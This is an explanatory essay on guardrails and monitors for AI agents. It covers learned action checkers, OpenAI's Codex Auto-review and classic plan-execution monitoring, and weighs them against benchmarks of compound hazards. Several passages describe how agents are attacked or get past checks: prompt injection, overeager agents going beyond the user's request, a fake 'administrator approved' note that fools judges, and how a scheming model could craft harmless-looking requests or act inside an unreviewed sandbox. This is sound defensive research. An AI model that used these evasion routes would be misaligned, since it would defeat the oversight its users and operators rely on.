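A program can easily test whether a file exists. It is much harder to write a rule that decides whether an email reveals private information, or whether a payment serves the user or an attacker. For such questions, developers train a language model to judge each action. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define its task as computing:

y = f(a, H, u, T)

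Here a is the proposed action, H the earlier actions and their results, u the user's request and T the descriptions of the tools. The output y is a label: safe, controversial or unsafe.

Their checker, TS-Guard, is a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps from agents' runs. For each step, the model had to predict whether the user's request was harmful, whether the action was connected to an attack, and whether the action was safe. Each wrong answer reduced the reward by a third of its maximum.

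Mou and colleagues compared TS-Guard with general LLMs and other guardrail models on 7,188 further steps, counting controversial actions as unsafe. On steps from AgentDojo, GPT-4o flagged all 352 unsafe actions, but its accuracy was only 55.7% because it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. TS-Guard flagged 315 of the unsafe actions and about 64 of the safe ones. On Agent Security Bench, TS-Guard reached 95.0% accuracy and GPT-4o 65.8%. But some of TS-Guard's training data came from other parts of that benchmark, so the AgentDojo result better indicates how TS-Guard would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

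When TS-Guard checked a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 56.2%. The agent also completed 42.8% of its users' tasks, up from 26.9%, partly because it received TS-Guard's reasons and could try something else.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its checker the same inputs but asks for a fuller diagnosis: whether the action is safe, whether the run contains a source of risk, what type of risk it is and, where possible, which step was unsafe. If an agent reads a malicious instruction and ignores it, its next action is safe even though the history contains an attack, and a checker that reacted to the attack alone would raise a false alarm.

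The checker learns this difference from matched examples. Software generates an unsafe run, keeps everything before the unsafe action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, so the checker cannot learn that a particular tool is always dangerous. Zheng and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, giving extra weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately at the time.

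They report these accuracies on single steps. AgentHarm, the second benchmark, consists largely of harmful requests from users:

| Checker | AgentDojo steps | AgentHarm steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.0% | 82.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 76.2% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 73.8% | 84.8% |

About 71% of the AgentDojo steps are safe, so a checker that approved everything would do nearly as well there as Llama Guard 3, a model built to moderate text. StepGuard's average is less than one point above TS-Guard's. Its main advantage is that it interferes little with agents' work. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 2.8 points. It interfered more on AgentHarm, where the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the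 completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

Every learned checker faces some version of this trade-off. It gives each action a risk score and blocks actions that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer unsafe actions through but blocks more safe ones. Ray proves that, for a single decision, combining or wrapping checkers cannot improve on the best trade-off their information allows.

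That best trade-off can still be poor. Ray asked 23 LLM judges to rate 132 instructions from AgentDojo. With a threshold meant to keep misses below 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% target, every judge blocked every instruction. The judges received only the instructions, without the history that TS-Guard and StepGuard receive, so the figures probably overstate the problem for those two. In another test, Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. The share of harmful instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

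### Codex Auto-review: checking at the edge of a sandbox

Developers can reduce false alarms by sending fewer actions to the checker. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It used to need the user's approval to do anything else, unless the user switched the restrictions off.

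*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that constant approval requests made users less careful. Some gave Codex full access, and others approved commands without understanding them. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

Auto-review sends these requests to a separate agent. Actions that the sandbox already permits run without review. At launch, the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the main agent because training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which pushes it to treat approval as an obstacle.

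According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool calls and results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can make its own read-only checks, but rarely does. Its policy is to deny actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, broadly weakening security or irreversibly destroying data. It also considers what the user wanted, and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

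Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times. The proportions depend on the task and the user's sandbox settings.

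The snapshot is not evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt people even less. OpenAI tested safety on artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in its real traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attacker tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. That fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the cases it let through were not serious.

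Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review guarantees nothing. Their testers misled it into approving commands it should have denied. They also warn against relying on it to stop a scheming model, one that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, to stop it from trying one request after another.

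The protection therefore depends on where the sandbox ends. If the old customer database is on a remote server, Codex has to reach outside the sandbox to delete it, and the reviewer checks the command. If the database is a file in the folder that Codex may edit, Codex can delete it without review. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable auto mode.

### Actions that the agent has not yet proposed

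The main objection to action checks is that they cannot account for later actions. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on LLM agents, but they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. The airline passenger lost a ticket because the cancellation broke no rule and the agent had not yet proposed the forbidden booking.

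Sometimes a checker needs only the record of earlier actions to prevent harm. Suppose an agent finds an internal document, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link to that folder. Each action looks routine, but a checker that remembers the first two can recognize the third as a leak and block it. The airline case is harder because the damage begins with the earlier action, so the checker would have to estimate where the run is heading to prevent it.

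Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a guardrail that makes such an estimate. It goes through these steps whenever the agent proposes an action:

1. A language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A small neural network combines them with a running summary of the task so far and predicts what the summary will be after the action. The summary stays the same size however long the task becomes.
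3. From this prediction, DreamGuard calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first, p_haz, estimates the risk that the action itself causes harm. The second, p_pre, estimates the risk that the run is building towards harm.
4. DreamGuard smooths p_pre over time, so that weak signs can add up. It keeps a long-running average, p_ema, and an average over the last few steps, p_win.
5. It combines the scores with a "noisy-or" rule, which usually has the form S = 1 − (1 − w₁p_haz)(1 − w₂p_ema)(1 − w₃p_win). The weights w determine how much each score counts, and one high score is enough to raise S.
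6. It blocks the action if p_haz reaches one threshold, holds it if S reaches another, and otherwise lets it run.

Lin and colleagues trained the second score on runs in which they knew the first hazardous action. The target was 1 for that action and the step just before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 for anything earlier. This taught the network to recognize what tends to precede harm. The researchers set the thresholds using safe runs, to limit false alarms.

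DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over many steps. It intervened 3.63 steps ahead on average and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. On ASSE-Security, where the danger more often lies in a single action, it intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

The gap between these results matters because Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on other runs from SafetyDrift and used the same thresholds everywhere. The SafetyDrift test set also appears small, since every detection rate they report for it is a multiple of 1/27. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs. Its ability to predict harm is thus well supported only for tasks like those it was trained on.

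In a test with a working agent, prediction added little. DreamGuard stopped the harm in 35 of 48 unsafe cases from ASSE-Security and TS-Guard stopped it in 32, while the agent completed the same share of harmless tasks with either. One of Lin and colleagues' examples also shows no early warning. As an agent updates a vulnerable software package, S rises to 0.34 while the agent reads files, falls below 0.01, and then jumps to 0.92 at the hazardous web request. DreamGuard holds the request, but an ordinary action check would have held it at the same point.

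Such a prediction is a guess based on similar runs, and it cannot replace reading the later steps. In the airline case, a checker might guess correctly because the passenger's request mentions the friend's credit card. It would have much less evidence if the agent chose the card itself after the cancellation.

DreamGuard also updates its estimate only when the agent proposes another action. If the copying takes six hours and the clean-up job removes the backup in the first hour, no action check will run for the next five.

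## The case for monitoring what the rest of the plan depends on

A program that checked for the backup file every few minutes would detect during the first hour of copying that the file was missing, but it is hard to decide what to monitor.

Thousands of things can change on a company's servers during a migration, and most of them don't affect the migration. Planning researchers derive the list of facts to monitor from the plan. A fact belongs on the list if the goal or a remaining action requires it and no remaining action will make it true before it is needed.

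### Working backwards from the goal

Regression finds these facts. It starts from the goal and goes back through the plan one action at a time. At each action it removes the facts that the action makes true, since they don't have to hold beforehand, and adds the action's preconditions. If Gᵢ₊₁ is the set of facts that must hold after action i, the set that must hold before it is:

Gᵢ = (Gᵢ₊₁ \ Addᵢ) ∪ Preᵢ

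The formula applies only if action i deletes nothing in Gᵢ₊₁. Otherwise, the plan can't reach its goal from action i, whatever the starting state.

The goal of the migration is that the application uses the new database (S) and the old one is retired (R). Suppose first that nobody has written a safety rule, so the switch requires C and the deletion requires only S. Working backward from the goal, we can list the conditions that the rest of the plan depends on at each point. Before the deletion, the list contains only S. Before the switch, it contains only C, and before the copy, it is empty. The first step has no preconditions to add, and B, the fact it makes true, is never on the list.

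With the safety rule, the deletion requires B, C and S, and the same procedure gives longer lists:

| Before this action | Without the safety rule | With the safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | none | none |
| 2. Copy | none | B |
| 3. Switch | C | B, C |
| 4. Delete | S | B, C, S |

B does not appear in the middle column, so a monitor built from that version of the plan would never check the backup, even though the plan has a step for making one. In the right-hand column, B stays on the list from the end of the first step until the deletion, which lets a monitor catch the clean-up job's damage before the switch.

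This works even if nobody foresaw the clean-up job. The monitor takes the facts to watch from the planning model and checks by observation whether they hold. A monitor that compared the two databases would therefore detect a customer's changed address, which a plan validator would miss.

### Triangle tables and PLANEX

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used this idea on a robot in the early 1970s. STRIPS made the robot's plans, and a program called PLANEX supervised their execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a first version that carried out only the part of a plan still needed for the task. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explained the triangle table, the format in which PLANEX stored a plan.

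The table below shows the migration with the safety rule included. Each column starts with the facts that one action adds and continues down until later actions remove them. Bold marks the facts that the action in that row, or the goal, requires.

| | Back up adds | Copy adds | Switch adds | Delete adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | | | | |
| 2. Copy | B | | | |
| 3. Switch | B | **C** | | |
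| 4. Delete | **B** | **C** | **S** | |
| Goal | B | C | **S** | **R** |

A full triangle table has one more column on the left, for required facts that were already true at the start. The migration plan needs no such facts.

The facts that must hold before an action are the bold ones in its row and every row below it, within the columns for earlier actions. Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle a kernel. The kernel for the switch covers the bottom three rows of the first two columns, and its bold facts are B and C, the same answer that regression gave. Fritz's survey of the field, *Execution Monitoring* (2005), notes that a kernel is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining actions, although the 1972 paper does not mention this.

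PLANEX first checks whether the goal already holds, and stops if it does. Otherwise it tests each action's kernel, from the last action to the first, until it finds one whose required facts are all true. It carries out that action and starts again from the goal check. If it finds no such kernel, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

Replanning after every action would also have dealt with most surprises, but Fikes and colleagues considered it too slow. In their tests, in a world of seven rooms and a few boxes, STRIPS needed between 3 and 14 minutes to produce plans of four to seven actions when it could not reuse older plans.

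Suppose the backup disappears after the copying, so only C is true. The goal is false, and the kernels for the deletion, the switch and the copy all require B. PLANEX therefore goes back to the first action and makes a new backup. At the next test, B and C are both true, so it continues with the switch and does not repeat the six-hour copy.

PLANEX can also skip actions that a lucky change has made unnecessary, which is dangerous when nobody has written the safety rule. At the start of the migration, B, C, S and R are all false. Without the rule, the kernel for the copy contains no required facts, so it counts as true, and PLANEX tests it before the kernel for the backup. PLANEX would therefore start with the copy and never make a backup, carrying out only three of the four steps a reviewer had approved. This would not be a malfunction, because the backup contributes nothing to the goal as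 written.

Fritz points out that PLANEX can also repeat an action forever if its model of the action's effects is wrong. For example, if the backup program finishes without writing a file, B stays false and PLANEX runs the program again. It also tests the kernels only between actions, so if the backup were lost in the first hour of copying, PLANEX would not detect the loss until the copying ended.

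### Recording why each step is there

SIPE, a planner that David Wilkins developed at the same institute in the 1980s, stores each step of a plan with the reasons for it. Wilkins (1985) explains in *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* that each goal in the plan points to the later step that depends on it, which shows how long the goal must stay true. SIPE does the same for facts that already hold and so need no action. For example, if last night's backup is still available, SIPE would not plan another one, but it would record that the backup must survive until the deletion.

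During execution, a person or another program reports anything unexpected to SIPE, which adds an imaginary action named "Mother Nature" to the plan, gives it the reported effects and works out what else must have changed. SIPE then searches the rest of the plan for six kinds of problem. For example, the last action may not have achieved its purpose, a fact a later step needs may have become false, or an assumption behind a later part of the plan may no longer hold.

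SIPE treats a lost assumption differently from a lost goal. In one of Wilkins's examples, John plans to take a taxi to the airport because his car is broken. While he is carrying out the plan, someone reports that the car works. He could still take the taxi, but he no longer has the original reason to. SIPE removes every step it planned for the taxi, including looking up the phone number, and replans the trip to the airport, presumably with John driving.

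The difference matters for safety because a plan can still be feasible after the reason for it no longer holds. Suppose the agent doesn't pause customer changes while it copies the records, because the application is closed for maintenance. If the application reopens early, the copying continues without an error, and any new address a customer enters is saved only in the old database. A system that had recorded the assumption that the application was closed could react to the reopening before any customer changed a record.

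When SIPE finds a problem, it tries to keep as much of the old plan as it can. It often starts by looking for another object that meets the same requirements. For instance, a robot that drops a screw and loses sight of it can take another from the supply. This can go wrong if the written requirements are too loose. B requires only that a backup exist, so SIPE could replace last night's lost backup with one from a year ago. To prevent this, the company would have to specify how recent the backup must be.

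*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) traces the system's major limitations to the assumption that the information SIPE receives about unexpected events is correct. For example, SIPE would accept a report that a backup exists without deciding whether to check it.

### Watching the interval between two steps

Glen Reece and Austin Tate at the University of Edinburgh studied the period between a fact becoming true and a later action relying on it. In *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure* (1994), they argue that testing facts only before and after each action is unreasonable when actions take a long time, because an event could undo an earlier result and the system might not find out for days.

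Their planner keeps a record of each link between the action that produces a fact and the action that needs it. For the migration with the safety rule, there are four records:

| Fact | Produced by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| B | Back up | Delete |
| C | Copy | Switch |
| C | Copy | Delete |
| S | Switch | Delete |

The planner sends these records to the execution system, which creates one monitor for each. A monitor becomes active when execution reaches its interval and expires when the interval ends. The monitor for B is therefore active throughout the copying and the switch. An example plan for moving people between towns on a fictional island produces 23 monitors.

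Whenever new information changes the system's model of the world, the system compares the change with the active monitors. If the action that should produce a monitored fact has not run yet, the system ignores the mismatch. If the action ran but failed, another component handles the failure. In the remaining cases, something else must have interfered, as the clean-up job did. The system can then restore the fact with another action, ask the planner for a repair, or give up the plan if there is too little time. If the backup is lost in the first hour, the system has five hours left for the repair.

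The monitors can also protect facts for steps that the execution system has not received yet. Suppose a manager authorises the backup and the copy on Monday but wants to wait until Friday to decide about the switch and the deletion. The planner can send the first two steps with a request to keep protecting B and C. If the backup disappears on Wednesday, the manager will know before deciding.

Reece and Tate describe their design but don't measure how well it works. They say the monitors add no overhead by themselves, because they only react to updates, but work best when sensors update the model often. If nothing in the system checks the backup folder, the monitor for B stays active for six hours without firing.

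An early warning may also be unnecessary. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that a driver will not reach for several hours. The jam blocks the route now but may clear before the driver arrives. Similarly, the backup storage might go offline for ten minutes during the copying. An alarm would then interrupt a safe plan, and each observation also uses resources. The developer must decide how long to wait before reacting, and a longer wait leaves less time for repairs.

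### Facts that influenced the choice of plan

The methods described so far monitor what the current plan needs. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) also monitors facts that led the planner to reject other plans. The monitors run while the planner is still working, since planning something like a large military operation can take days.

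In their example, a planner prefers to land a helicopter in Washington but chooses Pittsburgh because the weather in Washington isn't clear. One monitor watches the weather in Pittsburgh, where fog would make the current plan unusable. Another watches the weather in Washington, because the rejected plan would become possible if it cleared. For the migration, suppose the company would rather archive the old database than delete it, but has no storage space for an archive. If space became available, a monitor on storage could prompt the agent to reconsider before the deletion. An agent that watched only the current plan's conditions would miss this safer option.

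Some monitors track which items belong to a group. In an air campaign example, making a river impassable requires destroying every crossing that troops could use. If another crossing is discovered, the planner adds a goal to destroy it too. A similar problem may arise with a database, because the fact S refers to one application, but a colleague might connect a second application to the old database during the migration. All three facts that the deletion requires would still be true, yet the deletion would break the second application. A monitor could catch this if the company wrote the condition as "every application that uses the old database has moved" and the monitor kept checking which applications those were.

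Veloso and colleagues tested the monitors on artificial problems whose solutions had up to 30 steps. During planning, they made two facts true that allowed a shorter solution. The planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, saving more time when the change came early. In another test, they removed a fact the current plan relied on. The planner produced a faulty plan without monitoring and a correct one with it. They did not settle how a planner should decide whether a change is important enough to act on.

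Dannenhauer and Cox (2018) later used such monitors to direct an agent's perception towards changes that could affect its plans and goals. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* focuses on changes that help, on the grounds that most earlier work treated a broken assumption only as a cause of failure.

### Is the plan still valid, and still the best?

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, give the earlier methods a common mathematical formulation. To check whether the rest of a plan would pass a validator's test from the current state, they attach to each action the regression of the goal and of all the remaining preconditions. During execution, their algorithm carries out the latest action in the plan whose attached condition is true, as PLANEX does.

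The algorithm provably carries out an action exactly when the plan is valid if started from that action but not from any later one. This result holds for any planner that produces a sequence of actions, and for action descriptions more expressive than those of STRIPS. But like a validator's test, it does not cover unwritten safety rules.

Fritz and McIlraith then consider whether a valid plan is still the best one. The question came from robot football, where a system typically observes the state of the game ten times a second and has no time to replan after each observation. To answer it quickly, they keep the alternatives that the planner was considering when it finished. For the current plan and each alternative, they use regression to derive a formula for the estimated total cost in terms of the present state.

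In one of their examples, an agent must buy goods at one of two markets. The total cost is the driving cost plus the number of items times the price. Suppose driving to the depot costs 10 via market 1 and 20 via market 2, and each item costs 5 at market 1 and 4 at market 2. For 5 items, market 1 is cheaper, at 35 against 40. If the order grows to 20 items, market 2 becomes cheaper, at 100 against 110. The agent can discover this by recalculating two formulas, without planning again. If the price changes at a market that appears in neither formula, the agent has nothing to recalculate.

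Their program, Monoplex, recalculates only the formulas that mention a changed fact. Fritz and McIlraith tested it on nine shopping problems by changing one fact or number at a time, which gave 2,574 cases:

| Monoplex's finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan is still the best | 1,785 |
| The plan is no longer valid | 105 |
| The plan may no longer be the best | 684 |

On average, Monoplex was 209 times as fast as replanning from scratch, and it was slower in only 8 cases. In 545 cases the change affected no relevant fact, so some or all of the recalculation was unnecessary. On a second type of problem, Monoplex was about 140 times as fast.

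Of the 684 cases in the third row, 340 were false alarms, in which replanning showed that the old plan was still the best. Monoplex is designed to replan in doubtful cases, because settling every one would require more planning. Even so, it avoided most unnecessary replanning. The original plan was still the best in about 83% of all cases, so an agent that replanned after every change would usually have done so unnecessarily.

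These figures measure cost and speed, and a cheaper plan can be more dangerous. For example, storing the backup in a public folder might cost less than using a private one. If Monoplex detected that a cheaper plan had become available, it would call for replanning, and reviewers might not have seen the new plan. A system that relies on plan review would have to review that plan too.

### Plans whose steps can change places

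Some of the order in the migration plan is arbitrary. The copy must come before the switch and the switch before the deletion, but the safety rule only requires the backup to exist by the time of the deletion, so the backup could come first, second or third. A plan that specifies only the necessary order is called a partial-order plan.

Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, call such a plan viable if at least one permitted order would still lead to the goal from the current state, possibly after skipping some actions. Suppose again that the backup disappears after the copying. In the fixed order, the switch requires B and C, so the agent has to go back to the first step. In the flexible plan, C is enough to continue, because the agent can still make the backup at any time before the deletion.

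The method applies regression to the plan's endings and shares the work where they overlap. It then compiles the results into a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that determine the next action. When several endings would work, the method chooses the one with the fewest actions and breaks ties arbitrarily.

This flexibility can remove a protection that nobody wrote down. After the backup is lost, the plan can finish in three actions in either of two orders: back up, switch and delete, or switch, back up and delete. The method might choose the second, which satisfies the rule about the deletion but moves customers to the new database while no backup exists. A company that also wants a backup before the switch has to make the backup a precondition of the switch.

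In their experiments, Muise and colleagues made fixed plans flexible by dropping every ordering that the preconditions and effects did not justify. Without the safety rule, this method would also drop the ordering that puts the backup before the deletion, so the backup could run after it.

The first experiment measured the time needed to find the next action in 500 random states for each problem in five standard sets of planning problems. The decision diagram took between a half and a seventeenth of the time needed to test the conditions one by one, and was six times as fast on average. The time saved was sometimes only milliseconds. This comparison used plans with a fixed order, so the gain came from the diagram and not from flexible ordering.

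The measure of flexibility was the number of states in which each method could offer an action. The flexible plan covered between 1 and 2.5 times as many states as the fixed one. The count includes states that could never occur, so the practical benefit may be smaller.

The benefit was much larger on problems designed to show it. In one test of 1,000 trials, a random fact became false at every step. The flexible method always reached the goal, while the fixed order succeeded less often as the plans grew longer. This comparison depends on which fixed order the planner chooses, because one order would also have succeeded every time. In another test, random facts became true, and on the largest problem the flexible method needed about a quarter as many actions as the fixed order.

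The number of conditions limits the method. A plan with k actions that can run in any order has 2ᵏ − 1 different conditions, and Muise and colleagues found this unwieldy above about 15 actions. The migration would need only a handful of conditions because most of its order is fixed.

### What an LLM agent would need

Regression is still useful in planning research. A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work for the AAAI 2026 conference in which regression helped to learn planning policies. Those policies beat the previous state of the art. There is much less evidence on condition monitoring for LLM agents. The closest systems compare an action's result with what the agent expected. *As Expected?* does this for a batch of actions, and Soteria stops a run when a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract.

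Both comparisons could reveal a failed copy, but they would be less likely to reveal that a backup disappeared during a successful one, because the copying tool's result does not mention the backup. To detect that, the agent would have to list the backup among its expectations for the copy and check it again afterwards. The tests of Soteria's components by He and colleagues also do not isolate the effect of this comparison, so they do not show how much condition monitoring would add.

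Soteria's tool contracts contain much of the necessary information. For a declared plan without branches, a developer could apply regression to these contracts and have a small program check the resulting facts at regular intervals. The program would not need to call an LLM for facts it could look up directly. A plan with branches would need a separate list of facts for each path the agent might still take.

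The lists would be only as accurate as the contracts. Suppose the copying tool's contract wrongly guarantees a backup as well as a copy. Regression would then remove B from the list before the copy, and the monitor would not check for the backup during the copy.

An agent that chooses one step at a time presents a more basic problem, because it has no remaining plan to work back through. A developer could instead monitor a standing rule, such as a constraint in the style of Weld and Etzioni that a backup or the old database must always exist. But this rule would raise no alarm when the clean-up job removed the backup, because the old database would still exist. Losing the backup matters at that point only because the plan includes deleting the database later. An agent without a plan could receive the same warning only if it had at least declared that it intended to delete the database and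 would need the backup when it did.

Monitoring also depends on what the agent can observe. A program can test whether a backup file exists, but the file may be corrupt. The agent would have to restore the backup somewhere to confirm that it works, and doing that every few minutes would be impractical. The developer might run the full test once after the backup and then monitor only whether the file has changed.

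The safety condition still has to come from a person or a written policy. If no remaining action requires the backup folder to be private, regression will not put its privacy on the list, and somebody could make the folder public during the copying without triggering an alarm. Making privacy a precondition of the deletion would keep it on the list only until the deletion ran, but the backup would still contain the customers' records after that. For hazards like this, the monitor needs a rule that applies for as long as the data exist.

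## Which hazards each kind of check can see

A check can stop a hazard only if the evidence exists when the check runs and the check has access to it. For example, a rule that the backup folder must stay private helps only if the check has data on who can access the folder. In the migration, the evidence may lie in the order or combination of the agent's actions, in the arguments of one action (the names, addresses and amounts in the command), in the state of the world when the action runs, or in an effect missing from the planning model.

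| Where the evidence lies | Database case | Plan review | Action check | Condition monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order or combination of actions | The plan removes the backup to free disk space and later deletes the old database | Yes, before anything runs | Only at the deletion, when the backup has gone | Only after the backup has gone |
| Arguments of an action | The agent looks up the database's name and picks another team's | Only if the plan already gives the name | Yes | No |
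| State when the action runs | A customer changes an address after the copy | No | Yes, if it compares the two databases | Yes, soon after the change |
| An effect that nobody modelled | The deletion also erases the backup, which is on the same disk | No | No | Only after the deletion |

Removing the backup makes B false while the deletion still relies on B, so a monitor would raise an alarm immediately. The alarm would come before an action check on the deletion but after a plan review. Working backwards through the plan to build the monitor's list would also expose the conflict in advance, but that amounts to reviewing the plan.

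When the agent picks the wrong database, B, C and S all remain true because they describe the customer database, not the one in the command. A monitor that checks only those three facts therefore won't detect the mistake.

The hazard in the last row is the hardest to catch. Suppose the hosting company keeps the backup on the same disk as the old database, and deleting one erases both. B is true when a validator steps through the plan and when an action check looks for the backup just before the deletion. Only the deletion makes it false. An LLM that has read the hosting company's documentation might catch this, because it does not depend on the planning model, but it isn't guaranteed to.

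The table gives the best case for each check. A guardrail can have all the evidence it needs and still miss the hazard, as often happened in most of the tests below.

### Harm that no single step contains

A combination can consist of facts as well as actions. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, defines such a hazard exactly. Let I be the user's instruction and o₁, …, oₙ the screens the agent encounters. The function harm is true if a careful human reader, given that information, would judge that the action harms the person it is for. Each task must satisfy:

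harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

In the migration, one page might mention that the auditors need last year's invoices until March, and another that those invoices exist only in the old database. Neither page is alarming by itself, nor is the instruction to retire the database. Someone who approved the plan before the agent opened these pages could not have known about the conflict. An action check at the deletion could find it, but only if the guardrail received both pages. In *SEAM*, a task takes 10 to 12 steps by the shortest route and the harm comes with the final confirmation, so a check at that point would still be in time.

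In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 tasks in which each step looks like routine computer work but the steps together cause harm, such as leaked data, destroyed files or unauthorized access. They ran the tasks on three agent programs, mostly with open-weight models, and had another LLM judge each complete run. The share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 20.4% to 82.9%, and both the lowest and highest rates occurred in Claude Code, with different models. The agent program also made a large difference, but the direction depended on the model. Kimi-K2 caused harm in 24.6% of runs in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, while its successor, Kimi-K2.5, caused harm in 78.3% of runs in Claude Code and 50.0% in OpenClaw.

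These figures describe agents without a separate guardrail. Feng and colleagues also gave the text of the tasks to four guard models, which are small LLMs trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step, and at most 27% when given every step. The improvement with more context is consistent with the table, but even the best guard model missed almost three-quarters of the tasks.

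The guard models were tested on task descriptions rather than on the steps an agent took, so the result may not apply to checkers such as TS-Guard and StepGuard, which were trained on agents' steps. Every task in *AgentHazard* is also harmful, so a guard model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. *SEAM* avoids this problem by pairing each task with a harmless version, in which one changed fact makes the same action safe.

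In tasks where an early step does the damage, even a check on the full history comes too late. To prevent the damage, an action check would have to predict the rest of the run, as DreamGuard tries to do.

### Hazards that appear after the work has started

A plan review is of little use against a hazard that becomes visible only during execution. In one household task from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot has to put an apple on a plate, and it must open the cabinet to discover that the plate is dirty. The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, all in a physics simulator. A vision-language model, an LLM that also takes images, chooses the robot's actions one at a time and receives new images after each.

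Each safety condition has a trigger that determines when it applies. For example, a plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it, and the stove must be off at some point after the robot turns it on. Lu and colleagues call the first condition a pre-caution and the second a post-caution. They test pre-cautions during the run because a robot could put the apple on a dirty plate and wipe the plate afterwards. An audit of the final state would miss this violation because the plate would be clean by then.

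In the main tests, agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, completed 66.5% of the tasks but only 27.3% safely. It met 19.4% of the pre-cautions that came up and 53.2% of the post-cautions. When it was prompted to list the risks before planning, those figures rose to 52.7% and 73.3%. But it completed only 49.1% of the tasks, so the share it completed safely hardly changed, at 29.8%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

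Lu and colleagues tested agents, not guardrails, but their list of risks is relevant to where a guardrail belongs. Pre-cautions make up 24.2% of the risks, and an action check could enforce them by inspecting the plate or the stove just before the robot acts. The other 75.8% require the robot to do something later, which is the kind of rule Schneider's monitors cannot enforce. A plan reviewer could look for the step that turns off the stove, and a condition monitor could report a burner left on too long. Because the researchers designed the scenarios, these proportions do not show how common each type of risk is in real homes.

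### OSGuard: evidence on the screen

Computer work has many hazards of this type, where an action's safety depends on what else is present. For example, an instruction to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history is harmless, but the quickest way to do it is to delete everything. If the history also contains other entries, this destroys data that the user wanted to keep.

That example comes from *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which tested action checks on such cases in two ways. For the first test, people labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The guardrail received the user's instruction, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the proposed action. The labellers had the same information, so the guardrail had the evidence behind every label.

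| Guardrail | Accuracy on all 324 actions | Accuracy on 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 43.1% |

Gemini labelled every ordinary step correctly. Of the 58 actions in the last column, 31 were allowed, so a guardrail that approved everything would have been right 53% of the time. None of the guardrails clearly did better than that, though the sample is small and the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested DeAction, a guardrail designed to detect when an agent's actions go off task. It found only 21% of the unsafe actions among the full 324, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it was built on, found 48% with an ordinary prompt.

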